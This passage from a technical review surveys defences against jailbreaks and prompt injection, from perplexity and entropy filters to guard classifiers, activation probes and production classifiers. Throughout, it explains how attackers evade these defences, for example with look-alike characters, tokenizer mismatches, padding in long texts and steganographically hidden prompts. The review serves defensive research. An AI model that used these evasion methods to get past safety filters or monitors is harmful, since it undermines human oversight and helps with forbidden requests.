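The search programs improved soon after Jain and colleagues' tests. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated attack that adds fluent text to a request. The additions had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts. A perplexity filter had to reject more than 90 percent of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60 percent.

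Those tests used models that are now old, but newer measurements agree. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025, revised October 2026) compared unreadable and fluent attacks on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 cut the success rate of the unreadable attacks from 64.7 to 1.0 percent. It cut the success rate of the fluent attacks only from 76.9 to 76.0 percent, because their perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions.

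People who write jailbreaks by hand also have no reason to write gibberish. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records.

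Pratap and colleagues had defined the prompts they were interested in as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, so this result is not very surprising. It does show that such prompts are easy to find. Nobody had adapted them to get past a filter, and an attacker could have copied them from the internet.

A filter for an assistant that searches documents faces the same difficulty. *Area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 for perplexity on three collections of documents. The lowest was for financial texts, where the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), planting an attack raised a document's perplexity,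 but never above the highest value among the roughly 50,000 originals.

Another weakness of whole-text perplexity is that repeating a passage lowers it without making the text more natural. A language model predicts the second copy easily because the first copy is in its context. If a passage has a perplexity of 81 and the model predicts every token of each later copy with near certainty, four copies in a row have a perplexity of about 81^(1/4) = 3.

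*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition could bring the perplexity of malicious documents below that of clean ones. *GhostPrompt* (2026) describes a filter that flagged almost every attack until repetition lowered the scores and restored part of the attack's success. The filter also rejected an unacceptable share of harmless prompts.

Windowed filters should handle repetition better. The first copy of a passage gets the same token probabilities whether or not more copies follow, so the score of its worst window doesn't change. A bigram filter uses only neighbouring tokens, so distant copies don't affect it. Neither design helps against an attack that is fluent even without repetition.

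### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters on an assistant that reads a user's email and calendar (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The researchers planted text meant to make Gemini send out private data, such as the user's passport number. Among their attack methods, Beam Search produced strings of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produced readable instructions.

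On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75 percent of the Beam Search texts without rejecting any harmless emails. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68 percent while rejecting 1 percent of harmless emails. Windows of 20 tokens worked best in the data tested. With them, the filter caught 81 percent of the unreadable texts with no false rejections, and 90.5 percent when it could reject 0.5 percent of harmless emails. But on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught none of the readable texts from Actor Critic.

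Shi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 2.0, with a threshold that rejected 1 percent of harmless texts. The table shows how often each method's best text succeeded at stealing a passport number through a calendar event.

| Attack method | No filter | Filter, attacker unaware of it | Filter, attacker adapts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
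| Beam Search (unreadable) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The 97.8 percent for Beam Search seems to contradict the results on Gemini 1.5, where the filter caught most of these texts. The difference is probably due in part to what the experiments measured. The earlier one counted the share of attack texts that the filter caught, while the later one reported only the most successful text from each method. A method can therefore score high in the later experiment even if the filter catches three out of four of its texts.

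Two of the methods also did worse after adapting, which looks odd. Shi and colleagues suspect that a filter can give the search program a poor signal to follow without making the system any safer. An attacker can use a text from either search, so the higher of the two success rates matters to a defender. For TAP, that means the filter lowered the success rate from 100 to 99.8 percent.

### Measuring uncertainty instead of surprise

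Fluent attacks from search programs may still leave a statistical trace. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for it in the model's uncertainty before each token, which they measure by entropy:

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and ln 20 ≈ 3 if 20 tokens are equally likely. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the token that came next, entropy depends on how many tokens were plausible. A search program needs positions with many plausible tokens so that it can pick one that helps the attack and still reads well. The text it adds may therefore have unusually high entropy for a long stretch, even if no single token is surprising.

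The detector works in four steps:

1. Measure the entropy at each token of the application's own system prompt, and calculate the median and the typical spread around it.
2. For each token of the user's message, calculate *Z*ₜ, the number of spreads by which its entropy exceeds that median.
3. Keep a running total that cannot fall below zero: *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ).
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

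In ordinary text, high and low values roughly cancel. For *Z* values of 1, −1.5, 0.5 and −1, the total goes from 1 to 0, then to 0.5 and back to 0. If *Z* averages 0.8 over 50 tokens, the total climbs to about 40.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five families and the same number of ordinary prompts, using six open models. They chose ordinary prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Whole-text perplexity then did about as well as chance, with an AUC within 0.04 of 0.5 on every model. This result is largely due to the matching, but the matching was possible only because real questions with such perplexities exist.

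On Llama 2 7B, the entropy detector had an AUC of 0.88. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82, against 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. That improvement is useful, but a filter that flagged every message would score 0.67 on this test set, because half the messages are attacks. The detector also located attacks within messages more accurately. On the same model, 79.6 percent of its alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17 to 46 percent for windowed perplexity.

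The method detects traces of automated search, so there is no particular reason to expect it to flag a deceptive email that a person wrote. Like a perplexity filter, it compares a score with a threshold, so an adaptive attacker can try to craft text that passes.

### An exact answer to a different question

The bigram filter is highly transparent because anyone with the table of counts can recompute a score by hand, see which pairs caused a rejection, and confirm that the filter applied its threshold correctly. It is an exact test of whether any eight-token window scores 38,276 or more, just as a characters-per-token filter is an exact test of whether text crosses its threshold.

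Operators use the score as a sign of an attack because, in a sample of past texts, most unreadable attacks scored high and most ordinary messages scored low. That pattern depends on what attackers choose to write. Before anyone used such filters, attackers had no reason to make their search programs avoid rare pairs of tokens. Once a filter is in place, they do, and the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' study kept most of its success after switching to common pairs.

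Even a perfect measure of fluency would not solve this, because the error is treating fluency as evidence of good intentions. A well-written malicious request is natural text, and a better language model would probably give it a lower perplexity, as it would other good prose.

The scores are still useful as a first stage that takes little computation. They stop nearly all unreadable strings from attackers who haven't adapted, and they make each attempt more work for those who have. When an operator runs the target model itself, perplexity may need no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. As Jain and colleagues suggested, the operator can send high-scoring messages to a more careful check instead of blocking them. That check must consider what the message asks for, so it usually uses a trained classifier or another language model.

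## Classifiers and language models used as the filter

To distinguish a request for a report from a request for passwords, a filter has to assess whether the request fits the text it appears in, such as a calendar invitation. Designers therefore train a model on examples of attacks, or describe the task to a language model. Engineers call a model used this way a guard model.

### What goes in and what comes out

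A small fine-tuned classifier estimates the probability that a text is an attack. Its developers start with a compact language model, often one from the BERT family, and train it further on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The filter blocks a text if the probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, far smaller than the models it protects. LLM Guard, a screening toolkit that *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses as a ready-made baseline, relies on a similar classifier from Protect AI.

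A prompted language model is given the untrusted text and an instruction that explains what to look for, and it writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) studies this approach. A developer can change the policy by editing the instruction, but each verdict takes more computation than a classifier's. Meta's Llama Guard falls between the two designs because it is a language model trained specifically to give safety verdicts. Its third version comes in sizes of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

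A developer could also ask a language model whether a text is coherent. Most published guard models are built to detect attacks or harmful content instead, so the evidence is about those tasks. But several of their failures come from how models process text in general, and would probably affect a coherence check too.

### Changes that fool the guard but not the target

A classifier learns whatever patterns separated attacks from harmless texts in its training data, and some of these patterns are superficial. An attacker can remove a superficial pattern and keep the request. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guard models on texts altered in two ways. Some texts contained unusual characters, such as look-alike letters or invisible symbols. In others, a program changed the words that most influenced the verdict,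 for example by substituting synonyms or adding typos. The table shows how often five of the guards labelled altered prompt injections as harmless. It omits the sixth, from Nvidia, which detects only jailbreaks.

| Guard model | Unusual characters | Changed words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 62.9% |
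| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20.3% | 67.9% |

Meta's guard caught nearly all the changed words but missed most of the unusual characters, while Protect AI's second version handled unusual characters better than changed words. Converting text to its canonical form before it reaches the guard should prevent many of the failures in the first column. Only two of the twelve character methods often got past Protect AI's second version, and both hide text in invisible characters that an allow list would reject. Neither defense works against changed words, because synonyms are ordinary text.

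Keeping a guard private does not help much. Azure's service returns only a verdict, with no score that an attacker could use. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's open model to find which words mattered, changed those words, and tried the altered texts on Azure. This raised the evasion rate for seven of their eight word-changing methods on prompt injections, in one case from 63.0 to 72.1 percent.

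### Guards that follow the text they are judging

A prompted language model receives its instruction and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on models used to grade answers succeeded 25.3 to 45.7 percent of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was the most vulnerable under three of the four attack methods. Attacks also transferred from one open model to another 50.5 to 62.6 percent of the time, so a second judge adds less protection than it would if the two made unrelated mistakes. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) concerns a related failure, in which the guard judges something other than the text it was supposed to check.

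A classifier that can only return a number won't follow instructions in the text it checks, though an attacker can still fool it. If the filter is instead a language model prompted to judge the text, an operator can take the same precautions as for the target model, by keeping control tokens out of the untrusted text and telling the judge to treat that text as data. Ordinary code can also discard any reply except "safe" or "unsafe", but this doesn't stop an attacker who gets the judge to reply "safe".

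The defence Data Sentinel tries to use this weakness to detect attacks. It asks a checking model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails, Data Sentinel assumes it followed instructions in the text and blocks the text. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this defence in every case they tried, using texts that changed the target model's task but still let the checking model repeat the key.

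### The same text in different tokens

A guard and its target can split the same text into different tokens, just as an HTML sanitiser and a browser can parse the same page differently. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes small spelling changes that make the guard's tokenizer split a word that signals an attack into unfamiliar pieces, while the target model still responds to the word's original meaning.

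The risk depends on the guard's tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece split a word step by step, so a small change can alter how they divide the whole word. Unigram compares complete splits and picks the most probable, so it is more likely to keep the familiar word intact. The attack succeeded 2 to 12 percent of the time on injection detectors that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, and never on those that used Unigram. It succeeded far more often against filters for spam and toxic language. Re-tokenizing the text before the guard classifies it cut the average success rate from 33 to 13 percent without retraining.

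*Emoji Attack* (2024) found that Llama Guard and other language-model judges are also sensitive to where tokens begin and end. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an extreme case from image generators. If a word contains a look-alike letter, the filter's tokenizer may replace the whole word with a single "unknown" token, while the generator's tokenizer keeps recognisable pieces of it. A filter could prevent this by rejecting any text that produces an unknown token, but it would also block some rare but legitimate characters.

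A single tokenizer can also split a string in more than one valid way. For example, "tokenization" is usually split into "token" and "ization", but it can also be split into "token", "iza" and "tion". According to *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), unusual splits can evade safety classifiers. But an attacker can only choose the split by submitting tokens instead of text, which a server that does its own encoding does not allow.

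### Long texts and short windows

GPT-5.1 can process about 400,000 tokens at once, but Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512, or a few hundred words. The filter therefore scores a long text one window at a time, as with windowed perplexity, and blocks the text if any window's score reaches the threshold.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, took prompts that four guard models had caught when the prompts were short, and spread each one thinly through a much longer text. When ordinary prose filled the gaps, the guards missed between 92.3 and 100 percent of the prompts, because no single window of the longer text contained enough evidence for a guard to flag it. Overlapping the windows doesn't solve this, since each window still contains only a few of the telling words.

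Protect AI's guard detected all of these texts when the padding was meaningless, but missed 92.3 percent when the padding came from *Pride and Prejudice*. A filter that also required coherent text would therefore push attackers towards the padding that this guard detects least often.

An attack must get past the guard and also get the target model to comply. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the hidden request in all 200 cases that Zhou and colleagues gave it, but they counted refusals as recognition. Their evidence that a target model would comply is six examples on two models with little safety training.

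As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding up weak signals from neighbouring windows. They found that 99 percent of the scores for harmless long texts were below 0.1093. Their rule looks for at least two consecutive windows above that level and adds up the excess. In their example, three windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all well below the usual threshold of 0.5. The new score is

(0.3184 − 0.1093) + (0.3218 − 0.1093) + (0.3157 − 0.1093) = 0.628

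so the filter blocks the text. This is the only attack on which they demonstrate the rule. It would miss several others in their own results, where even the highest window scored about 0.03.

A stricter remedy is to limit the target model's input to what the guard can inspect in one piece. A program can check this exactly by counting tokens, but an assistant limited to 512 tokens could not summarise most reports or long email threads. A guard with a longer window would allow longer inputs but would cost more to run.

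### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The failures described so far come from studies that each examined one weakness. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against a determined attacker: three that reword the prompt, three that retrain the target model, four guard models, and two that rely on a secret.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. One used the model's internal gradients to choose tokens, and another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. A third used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts. The last was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. All four worked in a loop, proposing a text, seeing how the system responded, then keeping the best attempts and changing them. The researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence.

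The results were similar across very different designs. Against two defences that reworded the prompt, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1 percent, while the search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model retrained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent with the fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search.

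The table shows the results for the four guard models on AgentDojo. The last column is the share of tasks the agent completed with the guard in place.

| Guard model | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
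| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |

Protect AI's figures exclude some attacks that the guard blocked by accident, which may be why its rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than with no guard. PIGuard offered the most protection, but Gemini completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay resistant if adjusted to reject fewer harmless texts.

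Many of the successful texts looked like routine notes between colleagues, and a guard can't block these without also blocking many genuine notes. Combining several guards did not solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues still consider guard models useful, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. They also slow down the attackers they don't stop. On Gemini, the search typically needed 13 queries to find its first success without a guard, and between 21 and 46 with one. The extra queries hinder a casual attacker, but anyone who can automate them can easily make that many.

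An operator can hide the confidence scores that guided the search. But the people in the competition had less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the guards.

### How to test a filter

Testing a filter on a fixed list of attacks can be misleading, because it measures only how well the filter handles that list. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, the strongest defence let through 9.7 percent of a fixed set of attacks on one model, but a second language model given ten attempts at each goal succeeded on 45.0 percent of the goals. On another model, the fixed test ranked two of the defences in the wrong order.

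Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. An attacker that never saw the target's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled goals against the same defence. Hiding the filter's responses is therefore a weak substitute for making it more accurate. A useful test has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and measure the chance that at least one works.

Tests of a filter should include human attackers as well as automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 percent with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because many of them attempted each combination and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

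The share of submissions that succeed can also be a misleading measure of a filter. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of participants' submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard and 9.3 percent without it. The guard almost certainly did not help the attackers. The competition rewarded short attacks, so participants with a working attack had reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, which could inflate the success rate. Counting the tasks that at least one participant broke avoids this distortion.

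Automatic grading can mislead too. One attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, so the score did not measure how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They point out that the best result a defence can achieve in such a test is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed.

For a guard model, such a test should set the threshold in advance at a false rejection rate that users would tolerate. It should then run the guard together with the target model and count an attack as successful only if the text passes the guard and the target does what the attacker wants.

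### Training for consistent verdicts

These results may be due to poor training, and better training could stop guard models from relying on superficial features. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that a guard model rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98 percent likely to be safe, but rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as only 41 percent likely. They trained six guard models to give the same score to different wordings of the same text.

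For each text they generated *n* paraphrases and let the guard score them. They then chose a shared target *p̂* and trained the guard to reduce

*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

where *p*ᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase *i*. Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent partly by making them call more texts safe. Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, they set it near the lower scores.

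They measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict, averaged over texts the guard had rated safe, unsafe or ambiguous. This rate was 27.9 to 50.9 percent before training and 6.5 to 24.7 percent afterwards. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

The training carried over only partly to new styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, changed verdicts fell from 58.3 to 37.0 percent among texts it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5 to 10.0 percent among those it had confidently rated safe. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings of a model's replies. Pinneri and Louizos did not test what an attacker would do, which is search for a wording that still changes the verdict.

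### Reading the target model's activations

Another option is to replace the separate filter model with a monitor that looks for signs of an attack in the target model's own activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. The monitor works on the same tokens and context as the target, so an attacker can't use a tokenizer mismatch or a short context window to hide text from it.

An attacker can still aim at the monitor directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with those typical of a refusal. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the detector, and multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that the detector missed:

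evasion rate = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

The attack reduced detection to almost zero, which gave evasion rates of 78 percent on Llama 2 and 90 percent on Vicuna, another small open model.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector follows a prompt through the model's layers and records which known harmless prompts it most resembles at each one. Jailbreaks tend to start out close to harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones. The detector still caught 85 percent of the attacks on Vicuna that the researchers had designed to evade it. That is a large improvement, though it was measured on old models and against the researchers' own attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one through. Such attacks need access to the model's internals, which an operator can deny by keeping the model private.

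### Classifiers in production

The strongest evidence for learned filters comes from Anthropic, which uses them to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company replaced that design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, so the prompt looked innocent until the model put the pieces together. Others had the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. But the size of the loss varied, so attackers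 could probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. Later versions save computation by running a small check on every exchange and a larger one only on suspicious exchanges. In the current version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that turns the target model's activations into a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with its own.

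Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that made a protected model answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Such jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals in normal use | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
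| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These results are impressive for systems that refuse so little. After an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the current version, nobody had found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But the counts are too small to rank the later versions. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that got the two-stage system to answer all the questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

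A two-stage design depends on its lightweight first check missing few attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their earlier two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks. An early version of the layered defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, and it cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts. Those prompts accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks on that design, and its developers removed the classifier.

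Anthropic's classifiers also cover less than a general input filter. They detect a few dangerous subjects, and an emailed request for an assistant to forward someone's address involves none of them. Their current design also relies on the target model's reply, whereas an input filter has to decide before that model has written anything.

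## Why a filter weaker than the model can miss hidden instructions

An input filter has to check every message without keeping users waiting, so operators usually make it much smaller and faster than the target model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that follows instructions hidden in ordinary prose, and uses cryptography to prove that no filter running much faster than the model can reliably distinguish that prose from innocent text. The proof requires a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve, and a way to hide the puzzle in a text's choice of words.

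### A puzzle that takes a known amount of work

A time-lock puzzle conceals a message until someone has done a chosen amount of computation. In a design that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published in 1996, the puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The maker then picks a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A solver finds it by squaring *r*, keeping the remainder, squaring that, and so on until there have been *t* squarings.

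Suppose *p* is 11 and *q* is 23, so that *n* is 253, and solving the puzzle takes ten squarings modulo 253, starting from 3. The results are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108 and 26, so the solution is 26. Extra processors hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before it.

The maker knows *p* and *q*, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 220 here. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144, and 3¹⁴⁴ mod 253 is also 26. The shortcut saves little work on ten squarings. With a million squarings, though, the reduced exponent would still be below 220, so the maker would need only a few dozen multiplications. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from *n*.

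The solution then serves as a key. In binary, 26 is 11010. To hide the message 10011, the maker compares it with the key and writes 1 wherever the two differ:

10011 ⊕ 11010 = 01001

Comparing 01001 with the key in the same way restores the message. The full proof takes an extra step to derive the key from *s*, because some digits of a number can be easy to guess even when the whole number is hard to compute.

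Decades of experience suggest that repeated squaring has no other shortcut, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer would break this design. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles that should resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem works with those puzzles.

### Hiding the puzzle in ordinary wording

An attacker could paste the puzzle into a prompt as a long number. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that a filter might reject long random-looking numbers. To avoid rejection, Ball and colleagues spread the puzzle's bits across the wording of a normal message.

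Most messages can be worded in many ways. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each word according to its probability. The attacker uses the bits of the puzzle instead. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to four openings for an email. "Hi" can stand for 00, "Hello" for 01, "Dear all" for 10 and "Good morning" for 11. If "attach" and "enclose" are equally likely later on, they can stand for 0 and 1. The bits 101 then produce "Dear all, I enclose the report." Anyone with the same language model can recompute the probabilities and read 101 back from the text.

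Real probabilities are rarely this convenient. If one word has probability 1/4 and another has 3/4, the bits 00 select the first word, while 01, 10 and 11 all select the second. A reader who sees the second word cannot yet tell which of the three pairs produced it. The method carries this uncertainty into the next choice, and later words resolve it.

Steganography hides the existence of a message as well as its content. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) used a related technique to hide messages in text that human judges found realistic. In an example from *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the old model GPT-2 continues a sentence with about 25 words that carry a random 128-bit message. The passage rambles, but so does the one GPT-2 wrote without a message.

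That is about five bits per word. If *n* and *r* each have 2,048 bits, they would fit in about 800 words, the length of a long email. Newer models are usually more certain of the next word, so each word carries fewer bits, according to *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025). At one bit per word, the same two numbers would need about 4,100 words.

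### What the theorem proves

The theorem assumes a source of innocent prompts, *G*, a language model that produces prompts like those users write. *G* must have high entropy, meaning its text contains enough unpredictable choices to carry all the puzzle's bits. The filter has to accept most of what *G* produces. The filter's developers may query the target model as much as they like while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

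The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful prompt with its solution.
2. The attacker uses the resulting bits to choose the words of an ordinary message from *G*.
3. The filter reads the message and passes it.
4. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and decrypts the harmful prompt.
5. The model answers the harmful prompt. If it finds no harmful prompt in a message, it answers the visible text as usual.

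Ball and colleagues prove that for every such source *G* and every language model *M*, there is an attacker's program *G*′ and an altered model *M*′ with three properties. *M*′ responds to the hidden prompt almost exactly as *M* would if someone typed it openly. *M*′ behaves just like *M* on nearly all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the alteration. No sufficiently fast filter can distinguish the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G* by more than a small margin.

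A check for natural language doesn't help, because the hidden prompts read as naturally as the innocent ones. If the puzzle's bits were truly random, *G*′ would write each possible message almost exactly as often as *G* does. The bits are not truly random, but detecting this takes more computation than the filter has. If a fast coherence check rejected hidden prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, it could also be used to quickly distinguish puzzles from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

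So if a filter rejects 1 percent of the innocent messages from *G*, it also catches only about 1 percent of the hidden prompts, and a stricter threshold raises both figures together. The argument applies to perplexity scores, character lists, guard models and any future fast method.

The theorem requires a large difference in speed, however. It covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps, where *ε* is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If *ε* were 1/2, a puzzle of a million squarings would defeat filters limited to well under 1,000 steps. The theorem would not cover a filter that ran half as fast as the model.

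The hidden message is also very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which sets the size of the primes. For a parameter of 2,048, the logarithm is 11, so the message has a small multiple of 11 bits. That is enough to select a harmful prompt from a list that *M*′ already holds, but not to write out a new one.

### Shared keys and filters that edit

Ball and colleagues prove several versions of the claim that an attacker can hide longer messages and defeat slower filters if the model cooperates. "Polynomial time" in the table means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual definition of feasible computation. A polynomial-time filter can be slower than the target model.

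| What the attacker and the model share | What the proof assumes | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model |
| A secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Any that run in polynomial time |
| The model's public key, which the filter may also know | Public-key encryption is secure | Any that run in polynomial time |
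| A secret key, with a filter that may edit the prompt | A watermark exists that survives the edits | Any that run in polynomial time and make only those edits |

If the attacker and the model share a key, the attacker can encrypt the harmful prompt instead of using a puzzle, then hide the encrypted text in the choice of words as before. The encrypted text looks random to any polynomial-time filter that lacks the key.

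The last row concerns a filter that changes a prompt instead of rejecting it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that only someone with the key can detect. The attacker writes an innocent message containing a watermark, and *M*′ produces something harmful whenever it detects the watermark. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, the filter has to reject the message or let the watermark through. Fully provable watermarks do not yet exist, and the result depends on which edits the filter makes, since deleting the whole text would destroy any watermark.

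*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a different limit on filters that rewrite prompts. Each prompt has a harm score and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold, say 1. If the prompts form a continuous space, no filter can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, make every other prompt safe, and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. Consider prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, approaching a prompt that scores exactly 1. A filter that leaves all of these safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways must also leave the prompt that scores 1 unchanged, and that prompt is not safe.

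This result has limited bearing on text because it does not cover filters that reject prompts, and because text changes by at least one character at a time. Bhatt and colleagues also give a version for finite sets of prompts, but it only requires the filter to turn some unsafe prompt into the same text as a safe one, which most defenders would accept.

### Undecidable or merely expensive

A filter with enough time could find the hidden prompts of *G*′ by doing the same work as *M*′. An older argument concerns undecidable questions, which a filter could not settle even with unlimited time.

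*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem (1953) to filters that judge text by its meaning. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose a user sends an agent some code, and the filter has to determine whether the code will ever delete a file. The code might run a long calculation and delete a file only if the calculation finishes. The filter would then have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

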